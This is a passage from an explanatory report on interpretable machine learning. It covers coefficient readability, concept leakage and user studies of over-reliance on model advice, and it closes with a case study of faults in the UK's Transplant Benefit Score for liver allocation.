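Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, tested whether specialists can make this conversion. They surveyed AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, JPMorgan, and analyzed 36 people's answers. Respondents saw the coefficients of small models with two inputs, along with one case and the model's output for it, and had to predict how the output would change if one input changed. Half of the models were logistic regressions, and the others were versions of the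 same models converted to add up probabilities directly.

People could usually tell whether the output would rise or fall. When asked to choose the size of the change from four options, they most often answered "don't know" for the logistic models, and the second most common answer was wrong. Most answers for the converted models were correct, and the success rate was 23 to 50 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval). The respondents were not told what kind of model they were looking at, so the survey measures how people interpret bare coefficients. Doctors with a conversion chart might do better.

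The conversion replaces the S-shaped link between log-odds and probability with a straight line, cut off at 0 and 1. Asthma would then lower the predicted risk by 7.7 points for every patient, unless the result reached zero. Across a set of credit and bankruptcy datasets, the conversion lowered AUC by at most 0.003. But the converted model rounds any risk below about 7% to zero and any risk above about 93% to 100%. This might be acceptable for ranking loan applicants, but not for a hospital that has to distinguish a 1% risk of death from a 6% risk.

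An alternative is to show each patient's probability with and without a term, which is accurate for that patient but gives no general rule about asthma.

### Acting on a curve

An additive model's curve shows how its prediction differs between past cases with different values of an input, given the other inputs. It doesn't show the input's causal effect, which is what would happen to the outcome if someone changed the input and let the consequences follow. In the intensive care data, the EBM's risk curve dips near blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think this is probably because doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds. The dips help predict deaths, but raising a patient's blood pressure from 174 to 176 would not make that patient safer.

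In *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, Zapata Gonzalez (2026) measured how wrong such a reading can be. The data came from a simulated factory in which batch size affects energy use, and the number of workers is related to batch size but has no effect on energy. An additive model trained on all the inputs predicted energy use on new batches with an average error of 259 units, about 0.2%. When Zapata Gonzalez used the same model to predict energy use if every batch had 300 units, the average error rose to 16,522, or about 10%.

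The number of workers had a large effect on the model's predictions because it was correlated with batch size. This did no harm on ordinary test data, where the two continued to move together. But a manager who read the curve and cut staff to save energy would not have saved any.

Zapata Gonzalez tested a remedy that starts with a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, and fits a separate additive model for each variable using only its direct causes. A change in batch size then passes through the graph step by step. This cut the error on the 300-unit question to 656. The benefit was much smaller on four benchmark datasets, where the typical error on what-if questions fell only from 112% to 105% of the size of the outcome, still far too large to guide decisions. Zapata Gonzalez also gave the models the true graph, whereas a hospital would have to draw its own and could not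 fully check it.

### Concepts that carry more than their names

The readable last step of a concept bottleneck model is only as clear as the concept scores it uses. A score for tumor grade, for example, may contain information beyond what its name suggests, which researchers call leakage.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score images of handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". A second network then judged from those two scores alone whether each digit was odd or even. None of the images showed a four or a five, so the true answer for both concepts was always "no", which would allow only a guess that was right 50% of the time. The second network was right 69% of the time, so the scores carried information about the digits beyond the two concepts they were named for.

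It could do this because the scores are probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. A score depends on how close an image is to the boundary between fours and other digits, so it reflects the general shape of whatever digit is there. This leakage occurred even though the first network had learned nothing about the final task of telling odd numbers from even ones. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried removing the correlations between concepts, which failed because uncorrelated scores can still share information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that the scores are a compressed copy of the image, which keeps some of its structure.

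*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical medical example of a concept score that carries information about something else. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images, using concepts such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. The model may learn to encode signs of spread in the tumor grade score. A doctor who corrected a wrong tumor grade would then unknowingly erase the model's information about spread.

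To test whether a model's last step uses the concepts as named, researchers replace the concept scores with their true values and see whether its answers improve. Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on the same synthetic data, both about 99% accurate on the concepts and on the final answer. After the correction, one model reached the best possible accuracy, while the other fell 30 percentage points short of it.

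A model can pass this test and still leak, so Parisini and colleagues also measure leakage directly. For concept $i$ they compute

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i,y)-I(c_i,y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

where $c_i$ is the true concept, $\hat c_i$ the model's score for it and $y$ the correct answer. $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the answer. A positive value means that the score reveals more about the answer than the true concept does. In tests on synthetic data, bird photographs and skin lesions, higher values went with worse results after correction, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.84.

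Other researchers have proposed similar measures. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests whether the answer can be predicted from the concepts that should be least relevant to it. In its example, a model that has to recognize men encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose another information-based measure, which they tested mainly on synthetic data.

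A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found average scores of 0.05 to 0.11 for three of them and 0.002 for the fourth. The fourth scored lowest because it bypasses its concepts and predicts the answer from the image, so a reader learns little from the concepts about how it reached its answer.

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) attribute leakage to the training goal, which rewards each score for predicting its concept but doesn't prevent it from holding other information. They add a penalty for that extra information. A cruder remedy is to pass only yes-or-no values to the last step. Parisini and colleagues found essentially no leakage in models built this way, but such models lose accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues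 advise developers to check first whether the true concepts can predict the answer, and to abandon a concept-based model if not.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that incomplete concept lists are normal and that forbidding leakage makes models useless. On a bird recognition task with only 22 concepts, a model without leakage was right 47.6% of the time, while a model with 500 extra unnamed values was right 73.3% of the time. With suitable training, the second model's answers still improved when people corrected its concepts, and it gave the most weight to nearly the same concepts for each species as the model without leakage.

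This is a good argument for using some leaky models, but a weak one for trusting them because they are readable. The leaky model gets about 26 points of its accuracy from values that nobody can name, so a reader can check only part of its reasoning. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leaked information may include misleading clues, but sees this as a problem with neural networks in general. Anyone who chose a concept bottleneck to avoid that problem would still have it.

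### Choosing and editing curves

Since constraints cannot determine which curves are right, Zhang and colleagues think the best current compromise is to show experts several good models from the Rashomon set and let them choose. This would work well in the thermometer example, because an expert who saw models A, B and C side by side would learn that the data cannot separate the two readings, and would probably drop one reading or average the two.

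This approach would work less well for the Broward County models. An expert might see one model in which race matters and another in which it does not, with no way to tell from the data which is right, and the court would still need a single score. The approach also fails when every good model shares the same fault. The pneumonia project's rule learner, its logistic regression and the later additive model all linked asthma to a lower risk of death, so a panel comparing them would have found no disagreement on that point.

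The other remedy is to edit the curves by hand, as Caruana and colleagues proposed for the asthma term, but concurvity makes this less reliable. Suppose the invented hospital also records who has an inhaler, and almost all of its asthma patients have one but few other patients do. The fit might put all −0.4 on asthma, or it might put −0.1 on asthma and −0.3 on the inhaler. In the second case, deleting the asthma term leaves three quarters of the false protection in place. If staff instead remove asthma from the data and refit the model, the inhaler term will absorb nearly all of the −0.4. An editor has to look for every input that could stand in for the one being corrected, and may not know them all.

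Some oddities should also stay in the model. Smoothing away the drop at 332 in the intensive care model would raise the predicted risk of patients whose doctors saw no need for the measurement, most of whom really were at low risk. Recording "not measured" as a separate input would be a better repair. The dips in the blood pressure curve should stay if the hospital only wants to forecast deaths, but not if it uses the score to decide whom to treat.

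The hospital also can't check an edit by testing the model on its past records, because the uncorrected asthma term predicts outcomes in those records slightly better. A hospital that automatically keeps whichever version scores best would undo the doctors' correction.

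## Do people who see inside a model notice its mistakes?

Letting experts choose between models or redraw a curve protects patients only if the experts can recognize a bad term. The doctors on the pneumonia project recognized one, but a single success does not show how often people notice such errors. To measure this, researchers give people a model that makes mistakes, show some of them how it works, and compare how often the two groups follow its wrong advice, an error known as over-reliance.

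### Pricing apartments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighborhood with help from a linear regression. Some saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two inputs or eight, but both versions predicted the same rounded price for nearly all the apartments, so the groups differed only in what they could see of the model.

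In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of 12 apartments. All but a comparison group with no model guessed what a model would predict for each apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People who saw the coefficients of a two-input model guessed its predictions most accurately, so the display made the model easier to understand. But on ordinary apartments, they followed their model's predictions no more closely than people who used an eight-input model with its workings hidden, even though their model was more accurate than they were.

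The last two apartments were unusual. The researchers invented one, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model doesn't account for how many bathrooms an apartment needs, so the two extra ones added $700,000 to its predicted price. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The reported statistics imply a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). When the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, the gap was about a third of a standard deviation. These effects are small to moderate, but they are the opposite of what safety arguments assume. The other unusual apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who had no model priced it more accurately than people who had one.

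Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment. In a third experiment, 1,000 people priced all the apartments before they learned that there was a model. Those who then saw its coefficients corrected its mistakes about as well as the others did. In a fourth, with 800 people, half saw a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who didn't get the message, those who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the inflated price, by a little over a third of a standard deviation, but there was no significant difference among those who did. The fourth experiment is the better evidence that attention was the problem, because the message was randomly assigned.

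The researchers had found the model's weakness by noticing its large bathroom coefficient, and they picked apartments that would expose it. They say this would have been harder with an opaque model. The coefficients therefore helped people looking for faults in the model, even though they hindered people trying to price an apartment.

### Data scientists and additive models

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company each examine a model that predicts from 1994 census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Six had an EBM with its curves. The other five had an opaque model of similar accuracy with SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Several of the researchers, including Caruana, had helped develop the EBM software.

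The researchers built six common problems into the exercise and asked a question about each:

| Problem | Found by (out of 11) |
|---|---|
| The data are from 1994 and may be out of date | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Missing ages filled in with the average, 38 | 4 |
| Two inputs contain the same information | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
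| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |

Almost everyone noticed that the data were old, which takes no skill at reading plots. The researchers had planted the last four problems in the data, and the 11 participants noticed them 11 times out of a possible 44, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted. The filled-in ages are the same kind of fault as the average value that produced a sharp drop in the intensive care model's curve. Here the age curve spiked at 38, and one EBM user commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". On average, participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

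Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists using the same models. About half saw scrambled plots, with the names of the inputs swapped so that the least important ones appeared to matter most. EBM users answered questions about the plots more accurately than SHAP users and found the task less demanding. They also had less confidence in the model when the plots were scrambled. This is some evidence that people notice faults more easily with an inherently interpretable model than with a post-hoc explanation.

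Few respondents mentioned any suspicion, and about two thirds rated the model as more ready than not for use. Neither the tool they used nor the scrambling of the plots significantly affected that rating. Many relied on their experience with similar accuracy figures or made up a story to fit the plots, including some whose plots were nonsense.

### Emails and sparrows

The largest recent test concerns concept bottleneck models. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 people in total. In one, 363 people decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and the model's six concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed, and the model's concepts included "striped chest" and "white throat".

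Each person classified ten items, of which the model got eight right and two wrong. One group worked without AI, a second saw the model's answer, and a third saw the answer and which concepts the model had detected. A fourth group could also switch concepts on or off and see whether the answer changed. Nobody learned during the task whether their answers were correct.

| Share of correct answers | No AI | Answer only | Answer and concepts | Concepts people could change |
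|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, all | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Birds, all | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Birds the model got right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |
| Birds the model got wrong | about 69% | about 55% | about 50% | 60% |

The three approximate figures follow from the rows above them and could be off by about five points.

Concepts did help when the model was wrong about an email. On those emails, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer, a difference just within the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.047). But people without AI did about as well as those who saw the concepts, so the concepts seem to have undone harm from the model's wrong answers rather than made people better at spotting fraud. The fourth group, which could also change the concepts, did not do significantly better than the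 answer-only group on these emails.

On the bird photographs, concepts did not help people resist the model's errors. When the model was wrong, people with any form of AI support did worse than people without it, although none of these differences was statistically significant. The comparison with the no-AI group is also less certain in this study because the researchers excluded 38% of the people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks, and most of those who failed had been working without AI.

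About a third of the fourth group never used the switches to change a concept. When Bogani and colleagues leave these people out, the group's accuracy on the birds rises to 86%, significantly above the 79% of the answer-only group. They attribute this mainly to people resisting the model's errors better, but their detailed comparison with the answer-only group shows a significant difference only for birds the model got right. People who chose to use the switches may also have been more careful to begin with. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, because leaving out the inactive people made no difference in the email study.

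They conclude that concept models help under three conditions: people find the task difficult, the concepts are concrete and easy to identify, and people actively use them. These are conditions for gains in overall accuracy, which were clearest in the bird task. The only significant gain in cases where the model was wrong came in the email task, which was more familiar to people and used vaguer concepts. A designer who wants users to catch the model's errors therefore cannot assume that these three conditions are the right ones.

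People mostly changed concepts for good reasons. In the bird study, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had wrong and only 5% of those it had right. Such corrections can still make the model's predictions worse if concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named for.

### Added detail and misplaced trust

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test of an additive model with laypeople in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. They asked 280 people to forecast hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day. Half of them first saw the six curves of the model, which had an average error of about 80 bicycles. Some participants then had to choose between relying on the model and forecasting alone. Among them, 63.9% of those who had seen the curves chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who had not. Across the whole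 experiment, the average error was 108.8 bicycles with the curves and 115.9 without. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Letting people adjust the forecast had a much larger effect. When they could change the model's forecast by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose to use it, compared with 51.1% of those who had to accept it unchanged. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that one look at general curves does little to help someone judge a particular hour. Still, the curves could have helped people spot a likely error. The model has a single curve for the time of day, so it probably overestimates rentals at commuting time on days off, as other additive models without pair terms do. The study measured average error, so it does not show whether anyone used the curves to correct the forecasts for those hours.

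Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured how often people reject wrong advice. They asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. The advice came from GPT-5.1, a large language model, and the researchers selected cars so that it was right about exactly three in four. Everyone saw its overall verdict. Half also saw its verdicts from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone.

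| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts shown too |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 41.9% | 35.8% |
| Rejected wrong advice when the separate verdicts agreed | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Rejected wrong advice when they disagreed | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Seeing how the advice was put together led people to follow it more often, whether it was right or wrong. This happened only when the photographs and the technical details pointed the same way. People seem to have treated this agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right equally often whether or not the two agreed. Disagreement might have served as a warning, but people who saw it did not follow the advice any less often.

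GPT-5.1 is opaque, and its overall verdict came from a separate query rather than from adding up the other two. The experiment therefore tests a way of presenting advice, not an interpretable model. But people may well make the same mistake with an additive model. A doctor who sees that age, blood pressure and heart rate all raise a patient's predicted risk may treat them as three independent pieces of evidence, even though all three terms come from one model fitted to the same records.

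Whether it helps that people follow the model's advice more often depends on how harmful each kind of error is. In the car study, the advice was correct for three quarters of the cars, and people with the fuller display followed it 4.9 percentage points more often on those. On the remaining quarter, they rejected the wrong advice 6.1 points less often. Overall accuracy rose by about two points, too little for the study to distinguish from chance. By these estimates, the fuller display does more harm than good if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than about two and a half times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true in a hospital deciding whom to send home, where accepting wrong advice to discharge a patient can be fatal, while rejecting correct advice to do so takes up a bed for a night.

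Details unrelated to how a model works can have a similar effect. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. It is right 93.7% of the time, less often than if it predicted that everyone will pass (94.8%).

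The 83 participants each judged eight candidates while seeing the model's prediction. One group saw little more than the candidate's profile and where the model came from. A second also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw those figures plus charts of the candidate's scores and the actual results of similar candidates. All of this information was true, but none of it showed what the model based its predictions on. The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two. The rate at which people wrongly followed it rose from 75.3% to 89.3%. In the first group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender in the predictions, and fewer people did in the groups that saw more.

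Participants never saw the model's actual rule, and nobody worked it out, so the study does not show that people overlook discrimination in a model they can read. The rule fits in one sentence, and most people would probably object to it as soon as they saw it. But displays for interpretable models often include the same kinds of extra information, such as accuracy figures and comparisons with similar cases, which may make people less critical of the rule itself.

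### Why the results differ

Mishra and colleagues propose that information about how a system reached its answer is not evidence about the case, and that people need a way to check the answer. This explanation fits several of these experiments. A coefficient of $350,000 per bathroom doesn't show whether a third bathroom is worth that much in a one-bedroom apartment. The warning message prompted people to look at the apartment's details again, and the gap closed. Readers can similarly check an email concept such as "time pressure" by seeing whether the email urges haste.

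The bird study shows that this is not enough. Anyone can compare "striped chest" with a photograph, yet the concepts did not protect people from the model's errors. Participants' own knowledge may explain the difference. Most people have seen plenty of suspicious emails, so they could rely on their own judgment when a concept looked wrong. Participants in the bird study had seen only three example photographs of each species, so a wrong answer with plausible reasons could easily seem right.

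This is a problem for using readable models in safety-critical work. People gain most from advice on tasks they find difficult, and hospitals and courts have most reason to buy a model for those tasks. But people are also less able to tell when advice on a difficult task is wrong. A doctor who could reliably spot a wrong estimate of a patient's risk of death would need the estimate less.

The reader's role also matters. Someone using a model has one case to decide and little time to question the model's structure. A developer can look for faults that affect thousands of cases, and correcting one helps all of them. The two clearest successes involved faults of this kind. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the bathroom problem, and doctors explained the asthma rule when researchers asked them about it. Neither was an experiment, and nobody knows how many other faults those readers missed.

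The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study had a developer's role and still missed most of the planted faults. They knew how to build models, but most had little familiarity with the census data, and the questions did not indicate that anything was wrong. The pneumonia doctors knew the subject and were looking at a specific rule that someone else had already found odd. A review probably works best when the reviewers combine knowledge of modelling and of the subject and are asked to look for errors, but none of these experiments compared such a review with an ordinary one.

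Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate before they see the model, and hiding the model's workings until a user asks for them. Their fourth apartment experiment supports the warnings, and their third gives weaker support to asking for an estimate first. They did not test hiding the workings. Warnings depend on someone knowing which cases are unusual. The researchers wrote theirs for apartments they had designed to fool the model, but a hospital would need software to recognize unusual patients, and that software would make errors too.

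### Who has not taken part

Most participants in these experiments were laypeople recruited online, and the rest were data scientists. None of the experiments tested whether doctors, judges, loan officers or welfare caseworkers would notice an error planted in an additive model or a scoring system. Mishra and colleagues deliberately excluded professional car dealers and appraisers. Explanations did not help the 457 clinicians recognize a biased system, but those explanations were post-hoc, so the result may not carry over to inherently interpretable models.

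Bogani and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Furby and colleagues in which people with expertise in dermatology used a concept bottleneck model to classify images. The study had no comparison group that worked without AI or saw only the model's answer, so it cannot show whether the concepts helped the experts catch mistakes. Experts might catch more mistakes than laypeople because they can check more of what they see, or fewer if confidence makes them accept a plausible term without looking further, as many of the data scientists did.

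The stakes were also low, since a wrong answer cost participants at most part of a bonus, such as the £5 that Bogani and colleagues paid to the most accurate people in each group. Each experiment lasted one session, and wrong advice was common, at one case in five in the email and bird studies and one in four in the car study. In a hospital, a dangerous error might turn up once in several hundred patients, after months in which the model has been right. People probably become less watchful under those conditions, perhaps enough to outweigh any benefit from a clearer display.

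## Two readable models in public use: UK liver allocation and Amsterdam welfare checks

Two European public bodies have used readable models for decisions with much higher stakes than those in the online experiments. Since 2018 the UK has used regression formulas to decide which patient gets the first offer of a donated liver, and in 2023 the city of Amsterdam ran live welfare applications through an EBM, an additive model with one learned curve per input. Specialists could inspect every term in both models, but both had serious faults, and people found hardly any of them by reading the terms.

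### How the liver score works

UK hospitals used to allocate livers by region, giving priority to patients whose blood tests indicated the most severe disease. In 2013 a working group began comparing alternatives. It had to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it, according to *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the rulebook of NHS Blood and Transplant, the public agency that runs organ donation. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes simulations that compared the existing practice with ranking patients by need, expected success or benefit. In these simulations, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the list and gave the most years of life overall. The resulting Transplant Benefit Score took effect on 20 March 2018.

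The score is the time a patient can expect to live with the liver on offer, minus the time the same patient can expect to live without a transplant. Both estimates come from Cox regressions, the method behind the Scottish falls model:

$$S(t\mid x)=S_0(t)^{\exp(b_1x_1+\dots+b_px_p)}$$

Here $S(t\mid x)$ is the chance that a patient with characteristics $x$ is still alive after $t$ years, $S_0(t)$ is that chance for a reference patient, and each $b_j$ is the weight of one characteristic. One set of weights describes survival on the waiting list. Another describes survival after a transplant and includes facts about the donor, such as age and diabetes. The score compares the two predictions over five years:

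$$\text{TBS}=\int_0^5 S_{\text{with}}(t)\,dt-\int_0^5 S_{\text{without}}(t)\,dt$$

Each integral is the average number of years such a patient would live out of the next five. If the chance of being alive falls steadily from 100% today to zero in five years, the average is 2.5 years.

When a liver becomes available, a computer scores patients with a compatible blood group and a weight within 20 kilograms of the donor's, and the agency offers the liver to the highest scorer first. Some livers bypass the score. Emergency patients come before everyone else. A random 10% of the livers that reach the ordinary list go to patients with less common conditions, in order of waiting time. Hospitals choose the recipients when the donor died because the heart stopped.

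The agency uses two sets of regressions, one for patients with liver cancer and one for everyone else, because the data on the two groups came from different sources.

### Why the score favors older patients

Suppose a woman of 30 and a man of 65 have the same blood group, weight and test results. The numbers below are invented, but they follow the pattern that Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

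| | Woman, 30 | Man, 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived out of the next five, with transplant | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Years lived out of the next five, without | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| **Score: the difference** | **2.1** | **3.8** |
| Total years lived, with transplant | 33 | 13 |
| Total years lived, without | 3 | 0.7 |
| **Total gain** | **30** | **12.3** |

The man gets the liver, although the woman would gain more than twice as many years from it. The 4.5 in both columns is realistic. About 85% of recipients survive five years, so the average within that period is close to 4.5 years for most groups of patients. Since the first row is nearly the same for everyone, the subtraction mostly ranks patients by how soon they would die without a transplant. The woman would rank above the man only if her expected survival without a transplant fell below his 0.7 years.

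Some people would defend this result because the man will probably die first. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists two aims for the scheme: to gain more years of life from donated livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. For these two patients the aims conflict, and the score serves only the second. The working group had chosen benefit over need because benefit was supposed to serve both aims. Narayanan and colleagues found that the developers settled on five years because they had good data for that period but not for a longer one.

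This is a wrong-target problem, in which a model predicts, perhaps very accurately, something other than what its users care about. Reading the weights is a poor way to notice it. The age weight in the waiting-list regression correctly predicts that older patients die sooner, and a doctor could check the age weight in the other regression and approve that too. The young woman's disadvantage comes from subtracting one sensible prediction from another and ignoring everything after the fifth year.

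A patient group saw the problem in advance by thinking about what the score measures. Narayanan and colleagues quote the group telling the authorities in 2015 that the cap "underestimates the gain in life years" for younger patients, who would have to compete directly with all other adults. The scheme started with the cap, and a 2022 update kept it.

Later research confirmed the prediction. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organizations, quotes a 2024 modelling study by Attia, Stutchfield and other clinicians. In that study, older patients, including some not ill enough to qualify for the waiting list, had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with very severe disease. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

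### When cancer seemed to lengthen life

In a March 2023 letter in the *Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues reported that the formulas predicted longer survival without a transplant for patients with liver cancer than for otherwise identical patients without it. Longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers a patient's score, and Narayanan and colleagues report that patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in its first three years.

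No single weight in the formulas makes cancer look protective. In the pneumonia model, asthma had its own term, and a doctor could look at its sign. In the liver score, the effect of having cancer is the difference between two complete formulas. Here is a much simplified version with invented numbers, in which one measure of disease severity, $s$, determines the yearly death rate without a transplant:

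$$\text{without cancer: } e^{-3.0+0.06s}\qquad\qquad \text{with cancer: } e^{-2.4+0.02s}$$

In both formulas, worse disease raises the death rate, and the formula for patients with cancer starts from a higher rate, as a doctor would expect. At $s=10$ the rates are 0.09 without cancer and 0.11 with it. At $s=40$ they are 0.55 without cancer and 0.20 with it, so cancer appears to cut a very ill patient's risk by more than half. Someone who checked each formula separately would probably miss this and approve both.

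A reader could find the crossing point of formulas this short by hand. The real formulas each have many inputs, and the score subtracts one capped prediction from another, so to find the fault someone had to invent patients, run each of them through both sets of formulas and compare the results. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the original data may have been younger, or healthier in ways the formulas didn't capture.

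NHS Blood and Transplant had updated all the formulas' weights and baseline survival curves on 4 October 2022, before the letter appeared, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Narayanan and colleagues attribute this revision to the treatment of cancer patients. In April 2025, the patient organizations were still asking whether the revision had worked.

Other transplant clinicians, Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023), defended the score in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, a reply to the letter. According to a reader who commented on Narayanan and colleagues' essay, they argued that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. The same reader cites another reply, in which Qu and Schmelzle pointed out that MELD, the severity score the critics preferred, has its own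 problems with cancer patients.

These reasons might sometimes justify giving a cancer patient lower priority, but they don't justify the prediction. The formulas already include blood tests of liver function, and the comparison held those equal. A high chance that the cancer will return should lower the estimate of survival after a transplant, not raise the estimate of survival without one.

### Fewer deaths on the waiting list

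Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed and ran the scheme, report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in its first two years, without worse survival after transplants. The patient organizations accept that fewer people die waiting.

The agency's later figures are less clear-cut. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The period includes the pandemic, when the agency suspended the score for over three months and several hospitals temporarily stopped adult transplants. Survival at 90 days and one year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

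The improvement is also hard to credit to the formulas, because the UK moved from regional to national allocation on the same day. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the benefit came from this move, or from better assessment of who was close to death, and that predicting survival after a transplant contributed little.

The average outcome for the whole waiting list improved under the scheme, so supporters of tested performance could fairly say that it passed an important test. But the scheme would have passed any evaluation that counted only total deaths, even though the score was passing over cancer patients and young adults.

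On 11 September 2019, the agency accidentally included an untested change to the liver scheme in an update to its kidney and pancreas schemes. The change altered how many patients appeared as named candidates, and the agency removed it eight days later. The error was not in the published formulas, so reading them would not have revealed it.

### Is a score with 28 variables readable?

*Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* reports that the original score used 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The 2025 rulebook lists 16 about the patient and six about the donor. Four of these 22, such as tumor size, apply only to patients with cancer, and one never varies because the score covers only donors who died by brain-stem death criteria.

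Narayanan and colleagues call the underlying regressions interpretable but describe the score as too complex for doctors or patients to understand mentally. Both descriptions are right. The score is decomposable, in Lipton's terms, because its formulas have named inputs and fixed weights, so a statistician can say exactly how much a higher bilirubin level raises the predicted risk of death. It is not simulatable, because nobody can work out a patient's score in their head, and even the statistician could not tell from the weights alone how having cancer affects it.

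The UK liver allocation model was barely readable to the people it ranked. In November 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, had learned by accident that an algorithm would decide her place in the queue. Her liver doctors did not know the basics of how it worked, and when she asked for an explanation, health service staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. There was no way to appeal, and doctors could not override the score. In 2025 patient organizations complained that the weight of each variable was still unclear.

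Meredith eventually found a web calculator that Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, had built with his team. She could enter a patient's details and see the score and how much it favored older patients. She didn't need to understand the regressions to do this, and a calculator for an opaque model would have shown her the same thing if its owner had released one. The regressions helped indirectly, because independent researchers could reproduce them.

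The formulas' structure also made one repair easy. In May 2023, after discussion in its monitoring committee, the agency set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero in the non-cancer regressions. Everyone could agree on what this changed, as with the edit that Caruana and colleagues proposed for asthma. But other inputs, such as poor blood results, may still act as proxies for inpatient status.

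A larger revision is under way. An official review proposed replacing the benefit score with one based on need, according to *NLOS*, a response to the review's draft from PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic liver disease that often begins in early adulthood. The draft also recommended a simpler design, a calculator that patients and doctors could use, an appeals process, and no longer using age as an unadjusted variable. But older patients die sooner without a transplant, so more of them will probably die waiting if the score ignores this.

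In the *Medical Director Bulletin* for December 2025 to January 2026, the agency's medical director, Derek Manas, announced that the review was complete and that Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the 2023 letter about cancer patients, would lead the work of putting it into practice. Under its rulebook, the agency still allocates livers by the Transplant Benefit Score. PSC Support says that in September 2025 the agency had still not made adjustments it had agreed to more than five years earlier. The charity also wants hospitals to keep choosing recipients for the livers that bypass the score, because doctors have used that freedom to help patients whom the score ranks low.

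### Smart Check

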